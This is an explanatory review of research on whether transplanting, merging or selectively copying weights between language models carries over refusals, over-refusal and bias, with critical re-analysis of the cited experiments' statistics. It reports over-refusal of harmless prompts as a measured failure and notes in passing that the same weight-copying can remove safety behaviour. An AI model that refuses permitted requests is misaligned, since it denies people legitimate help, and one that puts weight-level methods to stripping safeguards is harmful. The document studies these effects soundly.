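# Whether copying layers between language models carries over refusals and other safety-relevant behaviour

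## What is copied, and what counts as carrying over a refusal

A large language model is a neural network that produces text a fragment at a time. Most current ones are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of a few dozen blocks of the same design, called layers. Training sets the numerical weights inside those layers. Many developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with the right hardware can copy layers from one model into another, or hold some layers fixed and retrain the rest. If a model refuses to help with a crime, will a second model that receives some of its layers refuse too? The same question applies to refusals of harmless requests and to harmful tendencies acquired in training.

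Developers reuse layers mainly because training is expensive. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes a family of methods that combine the weights of existing models at very little cost, with no further training. Sometimes developers reuse layers because they lack training data. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) wanted models that could do mathematics in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali and Japanese, languages with little mathematical training material. They trained one copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on English mathematics and another on general instructions in the target language, then combined layers from both into a single model. Every prompt passes through every layer of such a model, including prompts it should refuse, so the combined model may lose refusals that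 the original gave reliably or refuse requests that the developer wanted it to answer.

### A layer and the state it adds to

A transformer turns each fragment of its input into a long list of numbers. That list is the running state (researchers call it the residual stream), and each layer reads it and adds something to it. Lower layers are the ones nearer the input and higher layers the ones nearer the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer in two steps, leaving out some rescaling. With x for the running state:

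x′ = x + Attention(x)

new x = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention sublayer moves information between positions in the text, so the state at the last word of a request can include information from the first. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer works on each position separately. It multiplies the state by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Both sublayers only add their outputs to the state, so the state after any layer equals the original input plus the outputs of all the layers up to that point.

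This arrangement makes copying possible but also limits what a copy can do. A layer's weights determine how it responds to a given state, but the earlier layers produce that state. If layer 20 of one model replaces layer 20 of another, its input is whatever the second model's first 19 layers produce. If those layers never produce the signal that the copied layer responded to in its original model, the copy has no such signal to respond to.

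### The operations

Models usually go through two phases of training. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow or refuse instructions. Shorter rounds of training, called fine-tuning, then adapt the base model. A version fine-tuned for one language, task or behaviour is called an expert.

Freezing involves only one model. The developer leaves chosen weights unchanged while training the rest, and it is an open question whether the frozen weights still produce the old behaviour after the others have changed.

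A transplant copies weights from a donor model to a recipient. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) took pairs of models with the same architecture, one with safety training and one without. They made hybrids by replacing chosen matrices in the model without safety training with the matrices at the same positions in the safety-trained model. The chosen matrices can be those in a run of whole layers or in one kind of sublayer throughout the model, such as every MLP but no attention.

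Layer swapping combines whole layers from two expert models that share a starting point. In their 32-layer models, Bandarkar and colleagues took the bottom three to five layers and up to two top layers from the language expert, and most of the middle layers from the mathematics expert. Layers at each border between the two could optionally be averaged.

Merging combines models weight by weight instead of copying whole layers. It either averages the models' weights or adds weight differences. A weight difference is the fine-tuned weights minus the weights that fine-tuning started from. A graft adds a weight difference learned on one checkpoint, which is a saved version of a model, to a later or otherwise different checkpoint.

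Activation patching leaves all weights unchanged. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure for a single model. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal states, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one chosen state with the saved one, and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. The saved state can also come from a different model. Unlike a transplant, which copies how a layer responds to any input, patching copies only the result of one run.

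### Why the models need a common ancestor

Donor and recipient layers must have the same dimensions for a copied matrix to fit. For most of these operations, matching dimensions are not enough, because two networks can compute the same thing with weights that look unrelated. Song and Zheng explain that reordering the n hidden units of a layer (its intermediate values) does not change the network's output if the weights on either side are rearranged to match. A network with L such layers therefore has (n!)^L equivalent versions. Averaging two independently trained networks blends unrelated units, and performance usually collapses. Fine-tuning from shared weights avoids this because each unit keeps its position and roughly its role from pretraining.

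For the plain average of two fine-tuned models they also state a bound. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two sets of weights. The loss (the error that training minimises) of the average exceeds the mean loss of the two models by at most

(L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L now stands for how sharply the loss can curve, and where both models have trained to a point at which the loss is nearly level. Descendants of one base model lie close together, so the bound is small for them. It concerns loss averaged over data, however. A merged model could stay well inside it and still refuse fewer harmful requests than either parent.

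Copying a whole layer avoids the shuffling problem, because the matrices on both sides of the hidden units are copied together. But the layer also reads the model's running state, which is a list of numbers. Barez and colleagues point out that the architecture does not tie information to particular positions in that list, so it may lie along any direction. Two separately pretrained models can therefore write the same information in different directions, which a copied layer would misread. Short fine-tuning does not seem to cause this problem. Bandarkar and colleagues found no significant benefit from their averaged border layers, which they attribute to training too short for the experts' internal states to diverge. They conjecture that longer training would make such a buffer necessary. So when a transplant between distantly related models fails to carry over refusals, there are at least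 two possible explanations. The copied layers may have played no part in refusing, or they may have misread the recipient's running state.

### Capability and disposition

A capability is something a model can do, such as solving an equation in Swahili, while a disposition is something it tends to do, such as declining to write a threatening letter. A model that writes the letter may still be able to compose a polite refusal. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) call dispositions propensities and distinguish them from capabilities by their effect on success. More capability never reduces success, but too much or too little of a propensity can. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value ($15, against $10 and $5), and an agent can miss it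 by being too cautious or too reckless. They therefore model success as a curve that rises as the propensity increases, peaks within an ideal band and then falls.

Refusal fits this description well, although it also depends on a capability. To refuse the right requests, a model must distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which base models already do internally to some extent, and then act on the difference. A transplant could carry over either of these without the other. Counting how often the behaviour appears, which works for transplanted arithmetic, is therefore not a sound test of transplanted refusal, because a hybrid that refused every request would get a perfect score.

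### Three measures

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model explicitly declines. The unsafe rate is the share of answers that a judge, now often another language model, rates as harmful. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured over-refusal and harmful answers across 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation between the two (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B declined 11.12% of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.30% of toxic ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B declined only 0.26% of the harmless prompts but gave harmful answers to 29.71% of the toxic ones. Airavata did badly on both measures, at 40.70% and 11.70% respectively. Because these models were trained very differently, the comparison doesn't show what happens when a given model is made to refuse more. In that case,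 refusals of harmful and harmless prompts can rise together. When Zong and colleagues copied all the MLP weights of a safety-trained model into a related model without safety training, the hybrid refused 61 of 100 harmful prompts and 33 of 100 harmless ones. These figures are shares of the prompts on which the two models already disagreed, not ordinary refusal rates, because the researchers had kept only prompts that the donor refused and the recipient complied with.

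Refusal rate and unsafe rate do not add up to 100% either. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tests models on harmful chemistry requests and reports refusals separately, because a model may agree to help and then get the chemistry wrong. Other answers are unusable. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes an automated audit of 200 Chinese and Hindi answers that a judge had labelled non-harmful, all from four models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals, while 51.5% avoided the request by citing a language problem or were unusable as text. In larger models, most of the non-harmful answers were genuine refusals. Experiments with copied layers often use models of 7 or 8 billion weights, and careless copying can damage a model's command of language, so a falling unsafe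 rate in a hybrid is weak evidence of safety unless somebody has read the answers.

Studies also differ in what they count as a refusal. Zong and colleagues counted only explicit rejections prompted by the harmful or unethical implications of the request, and inspected every answer by hand. The labelling instructions in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) exclude warnings followed by a substantive answer, partial answers, and garbled text that does not clearly decline. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models whose training answers gave reasons against a harmful request, without any statement of refusal, stayed about as safe as the others and wrongly refused fewer harmless requests. Counting stock phrases such as "I cannot help with that" could therefore miss much of what a donor trained this way passes on.

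### Sufficient in one recipient

If a hybrid refuses and the measurement is sound, the transplant shows that the copied part was sufficient to cause refusal in that recipient on those prompts. An invented two-layer model shows the limits of this conclusion. Given a harmful request, the lower layer outputs a harm signal of strength h. The higher layer multiplies the signal by k and adds the product to a refusal score that starts at zero. The model refuses when the score is above 2.

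| Invented model | h | k | Score | Refuses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | 1 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| Recipient | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | no |
| Recipient with donor's higher layer | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | no |
| Recipient with donor's lower layer | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Recipient with both | 1 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| Second recipient | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | no |
| Second recipient with donor's higher layer | 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 | yes |

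Someone who tested only the first recipient, copying one layer at a time and counting refusals, would conclude that neither layer matters, even though each copy raised the score and copying both layers carries the refusal over completely. If they tested only the second recipient, they would conclude that refusal sits in the higher layer. The donor's weights are the same in both experiments, but the recipients already write harm signals of different strengths, and the donor's higher layer needs a harm signal h above 0.5.

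The opposite experiment tests whether a part of the donor is necessary by replacing it and checking whether refusal stops. In the table, the donor with the first recipient's lower layer scores 0.8 and stops refusing, while the donor with the second recipient's lower layer scores 2.4 and still refuses. Whether the donor's lower layer is necessary therefore depends on what replaces it.

Heimersheim and Nanda make the same distinction for activation patching. If a behaviour needs two components at once, breaking either one destroys it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, and breaking only one does not destroy it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) attributes the second case to redundancy, in which several components are each sufficient to flip the outcome, so any one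 of them need not be necessary. Real models have some of this redundancy. Researchers have found attention components that become active only when others fail, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution.

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to illustrate how such results get overstated. Intervening on a layer can show that the intervention changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is the refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against new kinds of attack. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models, they found that about half could be read more strongly than their methods justified. Zong and colleagues are fairly careful to describe their transplants as showing where safety-relevant information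 is stored, not how the model computes with it. With the invented numbers above, even that claim about location needs qualifying, because the two recipients would lead to different conclusions about where the information is stored.

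## Copying weights from a refusing model into one that complies

Zong and colleagues used two pairs of models in their transplant study of August 2026. In the Qwen pair, the donor is RealSafe-R1-7B and the recipient is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both models have 28 layers. In the Llama pair, where both models have 32 layers, the donor is a community model called saferlhf_ultra_sft and the recipient is listed as Llama-3.1-8B.

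The Qwen donor is an odd model to take refusals from. To make it, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025, *RealSafe-R1*) gave harmful prompts to the full-size DeepSeek-R1 with an instruction to refuse clearly, discarded responses without an explicit refusal, and fine-tuned the smaller model on the remaining 15,000. About 10,000 of the prompts were direct requests and 5,000 were jailbreaks, which disguise a request to get past a model's refusals. At 128 examples per update, one pass through this data takes about 117 updates, so the donor's weights probably stayed close to the recipient's.

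The training data contained no harmless prompts, and the effect shows on XSTest, a benchmark of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. The recipient fully refused 35.5% of the unsafe prompts and 8.4% of the safe ones, while the donor fully refused 98.0% and 88.8%. Zhang and colleagues call the increase on safe prompts slight, which is more accurate for their 32B model (from 4.8% to 18.8%) than for the 7B model in the transplant study. The Qwen experiments therefore test whether near-blanket refusal carries over, and the results might differ with a donor that better distinguishes safe prompts from unsafe ones.

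### The hybrids and the prompts

In some transplants, Zong and colleagues copied whole layers, either the first or second half of the network or five consecutive layers from the bottom, middle or top. In others, they copied only the MLPs or only the attention sublayers, from every layer. They then divided the MLPs into blocks of four consecutive layers (seven blocks in the Qwen models and eight in the Llama models) and copied these blocks singly and in combination.

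The prompts came from four benchmarks. TwinPrompt and SGXSTest contain harmful prompts paired with harmless ones, AdvBench contains only harmful instructions, and OR-Bench contains harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals. The researchers kept up to 30 prompts from each harmful set, choosing only those that the donor refused and the recipient answered. They filtered the harmless prompts in the same way.

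For the Qwen pair, they repeated the main experiments on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They built the prompts by attaching randomly drawn openings to paired actions, then applied the same filter. The table gives the results and the number of copied weights, calculated from the 7B model's dimensions in *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024). *Reviser* (2026), a study of text editing, lists the same dimensions for that model's successor, Qwen2.5-7B.

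| Copied from the donor | Weights copied (billions) | Harmful prompts refused (of 100) | Harmless prompts refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All MLPs | 5.70 | 61 | 33 |
| All attention sublayers | 0.82 | 8 | 2 |
| First half of the layers | 3.26 | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 3.26 | 44 | 7 |
| First five layers | 1.17 | 8 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 1.17 | 8 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 1.17 | 8 | 0 |
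| MLPs of layers 8–11 | 0.81 | 13 | 1 |

A gap of 61 to 8 is too large to be due to chance. The 30-prompt sets show the same pattern. In the Qwen pair, copying all MLPs produced 19 refusals on TwinPrompt, 17 on SGXSTest and 27 on AdvBench, while copying all attention weights produced 5, 2 and 10. In the Llama pair, copying the MLPs produced 21, 4 and 17 refusals, and copying the attention weights produced 5, 0 and 0. Copying weights therefore carried over refusals in both pairs, although copying every MLP still left 39 of the 100 harmful prompts unrefused. More refusals came from the second half of the donor in the Qwen pair and from the first half in the Llama pair.

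The small numbers in the table are harder to interpret. The models generated their answers with some randomness (a temperature of 0.6), so a recipient that answered a prompt during filtering might refuse it on a second attempt. This is a real possibility for the Qwen recipient, which already refused about a third of XSTest's unsafe prompts. Zong and colleagues don't report running the unmodified recipient again on the filtered prompts to count its refusals. Four very different transplants (the first five, middle five and last five layers, and all attention weights) each scored exactly 8. That may be a coincidence, but it could also happen if the unmodified recipient refused about 8 of these prompts anyway, in which case none of the four transplants carried over anything. The Llama pair is less affected by this problem, because most of its smaller transplants scored 0 out of 30.

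### MLP and attention weights at equal size

Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal transfers mainly through the MLPs. But an MLP sublayer is much larger than an attention sublayer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives the 8B model a running state of 4,096 numbers and an MLP with 14,336 hidden units. Each MLP in these models has three matrices of that shape. Attention has two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 and two smaller ones of 4,096 by 1,024. Per layer, that makes

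MLP: 3 × 4,096 × 14,336 ≈ 176 million weights

attention: 2 × 4,096 × 4,096 + 2 × 4,096 × 1,024 ≈ 42 million weights

The imbalance is larger in the Qwen models, at about 204 million to 29 million. Transplanting all MLPs therefore copied about seven times as many weights as transplanting all attention sublayers, and some of its advantage may come simply from copying more weights. Zong and colleagues don't report a control that copies equal numbers of MLP and attention weights.

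The paper's results allow a rough comparison between copying attention weights and copying a similar number of MLP weights. In the Qwen model, a single block of four MLPs has about 815 million weights, and all 28 attention sublayers together have about 822 million. On the 100 harmful prompts, the seven MLP blocks copied one at a time scored between 4 and 13, while the attention weights scored 8, tying with the third-best block. On AdvBench, the attention weights scored 10, the same as the best MLP block. They scored 5 on TwinPrompt, behind two of the seven blocks, and 2 on SGXSTest, behind five.

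In the Llama pair, two MLP blocks have about as many weights (1.41 billion) as all the attention sublayers together (1.34 billion). The two-block hybrids scored 4, 1 and 2 on the three benchmarks, and the attention hybrid scored 5, 0 and 0. The two-block hybrids were the best found in a search, so the comparison favours them.

So the finding holds for the MLPs as a whole, but there is little sign that an MLP weight matters more than an attention weight. This comparison is rough because the attention weights came from every layer while the MLP weights came from four adjacent layers, and spreading a transplant across layers may itself make it more effective. A better control would copy a seventh of the MLP weights from every layer. It might also account for how far training had moved each set of weights, since copying a weight that training barely changed has almost no effect.

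Attention weights may also matter more when copied with the MLPs than when copied alone. The donor refused all 100 harmful prompts during filtering, and the hybrid with all of the donor's MLPs refused 61. Apart from chance in the sampling, the other 39 refusals must depend on weights that the hybrid did not receive, which are mostly attention weights and the matrices that convert text to numbers and back. The attention weights produced at most 8 refusals when copied alone, but they could add several times that number in a hybrid that already had the donor's MLPs.

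### Layers 8 to 11

All MLP blocks within a model are the same size, so comparisons between them are fairer. The researchers ran a greedy search for each model pair on each harmful benchmark. They started from the recipient, tried copying each block in turn, and kept the one that produced the most refusals. They then tried adding each remaining block, and repeated this until they had copied every block. They broke ties by choosing the block that gave more answers that were safe in some other way. For seven blocks, the search tests 28 of the 127 possible combinations, so it can miss the best one.

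In all six searches, the first block kept was the MLPs of layers 8 to 11, counting from zero. Zong and colleagues take this as evidence that refusal-related weights are concentrated there in both Qwen and Llama models.

However, this block beat the runner-up by only one refusal in 30 in four of the six searches, and only on the tie-break in the other two. On SGXSTest, five of the seven Qwen blocks had 3 refusals each, and all eight Llama blocks had none. On the larger set of 100 prompts, the block scored 13 and the runner-up, layers 20 to 23, scored 11, a difference well within sampling error.

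The agreement among all six searches is still some evidence that the result is not due to chance. If each search had picked a block at random, all six would agree about once in 25,000 times. But the three searches within a pair used the same two models, so their results are not independent. If searches within a pair always agreed, the two pairs would match by chance about one time in eight. The true probability of chance agreement lies between these figures, and only testing more pairs of models can narrow it down. Research on activations also points to the middle layers, which makes the result more believable than these counts alone would.

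Even if layers 8 to 11 are the best single block, copying them alone produced only 13 refusals in 100, about a fifth of what copying all the MLPs together produced. In the Llama pair, copying single blocks produced only 4 refusals in 720 answers (eight blocks, three benchmarks and 30 prompts per benchmark). The same experiment in the Qwen pair produced 89 refusals in 630 answers. Zong and colleagues suggest that the amount and variety of a donor's safety training may affect how robustly that training is encoded, but they leave this for others to test.

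They also split the Qwen block into its four layers. Layer 8 did best, with 3, 5 and 6 refusals out of 30 on the three benchmarks, against 7, 3 and 10 for the full block. These numbers are also small, and they mainly show that combining layers can have erratic effects. On SGXSTest, layer 8 alone produced 5 refusals and layer 10 alone produced 1, but a hybrid with both produced none.

### Why more donor weights can produce fewer refusals

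The greedy search on the 100 harmful prompts went as follows.

| Blocks copied | MLPs added at this step | Harmful prompts refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | layers 8–11 | 13 |
| 2 | layers 16–19 | 29 |
| 3 | layers 20–23 | 42 |
| 4 | layers 24–27 | 52 |
| 5 | layers 4–7 | 54 |
| 6 | layers 12–15 | 64 |
| 7 | layers 0–3 | 61 |

Adding layers 16 to 19 raised the count by 16, but those layers alone raised it by at most 7, so a block's effect is not fixed. The count fell at the last step, even though the hybrid became more like the donor. The count also fell at least once in five of the six searches on the smaller sets.

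Copying more blocks can reduce refusal because training adjusts all of a model's weights together for their combined result. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses when a score exceeds 2. On some harmful prompt, the donor's block A adds 3 to the score, block B subtracts 1.5 and block C adds 2, so the donor scores 3.5 and refuses. If the recipient's own blocks add nothing, a hybrid with only A scores 3 and refuses, but one with A and B scores 1.5 and complies. In the donor, C offsets B's reduction, but the hybrid doesn't have C.

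In a real network, replacing the first four layers (0 to 3) also changes the input of every later sublayer, including the attention sublayers that still have the recipient's weights. A donor MLP that worked well on the old input may work worse on the new one. Zong and colleagues did not test either explanation, but they plan to study the internal states of these blocks.

Part of the decline may also be an artefact of the search. At each step the researchers kept the hybrid with the most refusals, and with random sampling, chance will often have raised that hybrid's count slightly. At the sixth step they chose between two candidates, but at the seventh only one block remained. If that last block had no effect, the lack of selection would still produce a drop of about the size observed, from 64 to 61.

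Their OR-Bench results suggest how large the random variation is. They copied the blocks in three different orders, one from each harmful benchmark, and counted over-refusals on 30 harmless prompts after each step. Once all seven Qwen blocks are in place, the three hybrids are the same model, yet the counts were 3, 3 and 6. Random sampling is the likelier cause, since the weights are identical, though Zong and colleagues describe the range as depending on the order. Several of the falls in their searches are of one or two refusals in 30, smaller than this difference between runs of one model.

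Some of the changes are too large to dismiss in this way. In the Llama pair, copying only the MLPs of layers 20 to 23 produced no refusals on any benchmark. Copying them last, after the other seven blocks, raised the number of refusals from 12 to 21 on TwinPrompt and from 12 to 17 on AdvBench. On SGXSTest, copying them seventh reduced refusals from 8 to 4.

### Over-refusal comes along too

The Qwen donor refused all 200 prompts in the larger experiment, so copying all its MLPs in effect carried over three fifths of its correct refusals and about a third of its mistaken ones. Smaller transplants were more selective. Copying only the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 produced 13 correct refusals and 1 mistaken one.

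A refusal threshold in the recipient would explain this pattern. If harmful prompts already bring the recipient closer to refusing than harmless ones do, a small increase in its tendency to refuse would make it refuse some harmful prompts and almost no harmless ones, while a larger increase would make it refuse both kinds. The selectivity would then come from the recipient, and the donor would mostly add a general tendency to refuse. The donor's refusal of 88.8% of safe prompts on XSTest fits this explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it directly.

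Stopping before all the blocks are copied might keep the correct refusals with fewer mistaken ones. On TwinPrompt, copying six of the seven Qwen blocks gave 24 correct and 9 mistaken refusals out of 30 each, better on both counts than the 19 and 11 from copying all seven. The larger experiment cannot confirm this, because Zong and colleagues list a different order of blocks for the harmless prompts than for the harmful ones. Over-refusals rose from 1 to 2, 7, 14, 18, 23 and 33 as blocks were added, but the 23 at six blocks and the 64 correct refusals at six blocks seem to come from two different hybrids. Only the counts for one block and for all seven come from the same model on both sets of prompts.

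The order from AdvBench generally led to more over-refusal on OR-Bench than the order from SGXSTest, which also produced fewer correct refusals. Zong and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which a developer who picks blocks using only harmful prompts is likely to pick ones that also make the model refuse harmless requests. The direction of the effect is plausible, but counts of 0 to 6 out of 30 are too small to estimate its size.

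They also suggest that the Llama donor passes on a more selective kind of refusal, because its hybrids refused none of the harmless TwinPrompt prompts. But only five such prompts were left after filtering. If the true refusal rate were as high as in the Qwen pair (11 of 30), there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing no refusals in five prompts. The Llama hybrid with all the donor's MLPs doesn't look selective on SGXSTest, where it refused 4 of 30 harmful prompts and 3 of 18 harmless ones.

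### Which Llama was the recipient?

The comparison between the two pairs has another weakness. Zong and colleagues describe the Llama recipient, Llama-3.1-8B, as an unaligned base model, but the donor as a fine-tuned version of the "instruct variant", which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and to refuse. The hosting company Featherless (2025) also gives Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the donor's starting point on its page for *skyai798/saferlhf_ultra_sft*, though a vendor's summary is weak evidence.

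The recipient's name suggests that it was the pretrained base model, but the wording doesn't rule out the instruct version. If it was the base model, donor and recipient differ by all of Meta's instruction and safety training plus the later fine-tuning. A four-layer block would then be a small part of a very large change, which could explain why single blocks did so little. The copied weights would also have had to supply the ability to hold a conversation before the hybrids could refuse anything. If the recipient was the instruct version, the two models differ only by the last round of fine-tuning, and the filter would have selected prompts that the recipient answered despite Meta's safety training. The experiment would then have tested adding refusals to a model that already refused many prompts.

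Zong and colleagues acknowledge that two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion weights are a narrow basis for general claims about where safety training is stored. They also note that the 100-prompt experiment addresses the problem of small samples but doesn't rule out any effect of the filter, because it used the same filter. Nobody has yet shown how these hybrids behave on an ordinary mixture of requests.

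### Copying selected weights

Whole sublayers are a coarse unit to copy. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* found in 2024, by changing activations, that about 5% of neurons were enough to restore over 90% of safety performance. In *CNT* (March 2026), Zhao, Gong and colleagues applied a similar idea to weights. Their method, Cross-Model Neuron Transfer, searches the whole network for the weights that matter most to a chosen behaviour and copies only those. Despite the name, it copies individual entries in the weight matrices, so the rest of a neuron's weights may stay unchanged.

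The donor and recipient must have the same architecture. To check that they are compatible, the researchers copy a random 10% of the donor's weights into the recipient and measure how much its predictions of the next word change. They average the change over several repeats, and a smaller average means a better match. Llama-3-8B paired with models derived from it averaged 0.013, and Llama-3.1-8B paired with those same models averaged 0.039. This fits the expectation that copying works best between closely related models.

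The next step is to isolate refusal by having a commercial chatbot write a harmless counterpart to each harmful request, with nearly the same wording and topic. One example pairs a question about carrying out a phishing attack with one about protecting against phishing. Because the two requests are so similar, the contrast between them mostly reflects refusal rather than differences in sentence structure or subject.

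The researchers then score every weight. To add refusals, they define an error L with two parts: how far a model's output is from the donor's on the harmful requests, and how far it is from the original recipient's on the harmless ones. They move from the recipient's weights to the donor's in N equal steps along a straight line, and at each step they calculate how L responds to a small change in each weight. With r for the recipient's value of a weight and d for the donor's, its score is

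score = −(d − r) × (average slope of L with respect to that weight along the line)

A high score means that changing the weight to the donor's value should reduce the error. The method copies the highest-scoring weights from all layers. It starts with a fairly large share and keeps halving it until the hybrid no longer meets the researchers' criteria for both the new behaviour and general ability, then returns to the last share that met them. Because L includes the harmless requests, the selection of weights penalises over-refusal from the start, whereas Zong and colleagues' greedy search used only harmful prompts.

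Zhao and colleagues copied weights from Llama-3-8B-Instruct into two related models with weak safety behaviour. They measured refusal accuracy, the share of 300 harmful requests refused and 300 benign requests accepted. Copying 0.023% of the weights, or nearly 2 million, into Hermes-2-Pro-Llama-3-8B raised its refusal accuracy by 44.67 percentage points. Copying 0.012% into a Salesforce model raised its accuracy by 37.00 points. Both models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose by about a quarter of a point. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, raised refusal accuracy by 34.34 and 33.5 points on the same two models. A third method, which edits weights without copying from another model, raised it by less and made more than 40% of the answers to harmful requests garbled or irrelevant.

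Hermes ended at about 95%, which implies that it began near 50%, the score of a model that answers everything. Even if all its remaining errors were refusals of benign requests, it refused at most 11% of benign requests. This is a better balance than any large transplant in the Qwen pair achieved, but the tests are not equally hard. Zong and colleagues kept only the harmless prompts that their donor refused, while Zhao and colleagues describe no such filter. Zhao and colleagues also report identifying refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", while Zong and colleagues read the answers.

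The experiment on bias, unlike the work on refusal, includes a control in which the same number of randomly chosen weights is copied. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on stereotyped examples about race, gender, profession and religion, then copied selected weights from the original model into the biased one. On a scale where 50 means no bias, this lowered the biased model's score from 77.47 to 64.73, slightly better than the original model's 65.66. Copying randomly chosen weights gave 77.12 and choosing weights by a simpler calculation gave 75.48, so with this number of weights, the reduction in bias depended almost entirely on which ones were copied.

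This was an easy case for a transplant, though. The recipient was a fine-tuned copy of the donor, so copying donor weights back partly reversed the training that had caused the bias. The researchers also used the same dataset to create the bias and to locate the weights to copy. It is unclear how many weights they copied. They give the share as 0.023, which is 2.3% of the model by their definition, but elsewhere they say they typically copied between 0.012% and 0.24%.

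The same operation can also remove safety behaviour.

As in the greedy searches, copying more was not always better. When Zhao and colleagues increased the share of copied weights for Hermes, performance rose to a peak, then levelled off or declined, which they attribute to copied weights that fit the recipient less well. The two studies differ on how concentrated refusal is. Zong and colleagues copied 815 million adjacent MLP weights and got 13 refusals in 100, while Zhao and colleagues copied fewer than 2 million weights from anywhere in the network and brought a model from almost no refusals to nearly the right set of refusals. Their models and prompts differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. One possible explanation for the contrast is that the weights that matter for refusal are few and scattered over many layers, so any one block contains only some of them. Another is that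 the scoring may have picked out weights that efficiently make this recipient refuse but have no special role in the donor's own refusals.

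## Whether lower or higher layers decide behaviour

When Zong and colleagues copied half of a donor's layers at a time, the higher half carried over refusal better than the lower half in one pair of models and much worse in the other. Copying the higher layers may therefore not be enough to carry over such a behaviour, even though fine-tuning usually changes them more than the lower layers and the answer comes out of the top layer. The table shows how many harmful prompts each hybrid refused.

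| Harmful prompts | Qwen, lower half copied | Qwen, higher half copied | Llama, lower half copied | Llama, higher half copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt (30) | 8 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| SGXSTest (30) | 11 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| AdvBench (30) | 10 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Larger set (100) | 24 | 44 | not tested | not tested |

The gap of 44 to 24 in the Qwen pair is too large to attribute to chance, although the two halves were about level on two of the three smaller sets. In the Llama pair, every refusal on TwinPrompt and AdvBench came from copying the lower half. A stricter version of the claim, that the last few layers are enough, fails in both pairs. On the larger set, copying the top five layers produced no more refusals than copying the bottom five in the Qwen pair, and none in the Llama pair.

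Testing each half separately also hides how much the halves depend on each other. The Llama donor refused all 30 SGXSTest prompts during filtering, but the hybrids with either half of its layers refused only 2 each. Unless chance in the sampling explains the difference, most of the donor's refusals must have needed a set of weights that neither hybrid had in full, as in the invented two-layer model where neither layer worked alone. On TwinPrompt, the hybrid with the donor's higher half refused no prompts, but the complete donor refused 12 more than the hybrid with its lower half, so the higher half may well have contributed to those 12.

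Differences between the recipients could explain why the results differ between pairs. The Qwen recipient already refused some harmful requests, so its lower layers probably supply much of what the donor's higher layers need to refuse. If the Llama recipient was the pretrained base model, its lower layers had no training in answering requests, and the donor's higher layers may have received states they could not use. Zong and colleagues did not test this explanation, and a single cut in the middle of the network provides little evidence.

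### Moving the cut through the network

A stitched model combines the lower layers of one model with the higher layers of another. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) stitched base models to their fine-tuned versions and varied the number of layers from each. The models read German texts and judged whether a human or an AI had written them, a task unrelated to refusal. The main set of texts for the stitching experiments was 119 summaries printed in textbooks and 119 ChatGPT summaries of the same chapters.

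Laubrock scored each text by comparing the probabilities that a model gave to the two possible answers, "KI" (AI) and "Mensch" (human):

score = log P("KI") − log P("Mensch")

A model that can tell the texts apart should give higher scores to the AI texts. Let AUC be the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. The measure of sensitivity is then

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

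where z converts a probability into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a d′ of 0, while an AUC of 0.76 gives a d′ of about 1. A negative d′ means that the model tends to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

Unlike a count of answers, d′ does not depend on a model's threshold for choosing one answer over the other. This mattered because the models often gave the same answer to nearly every text, even when their scores ranked the texts better or worse than chance. The same calculation would work for transplanted refusals. An experimenter could score each prompt by how strongly the hybrid favours refusing over complying, then compare the scores for harmful and harmless prompts. If the donor only made the recipient more likely to refuse every prompt, d′ would stay roughly the same.

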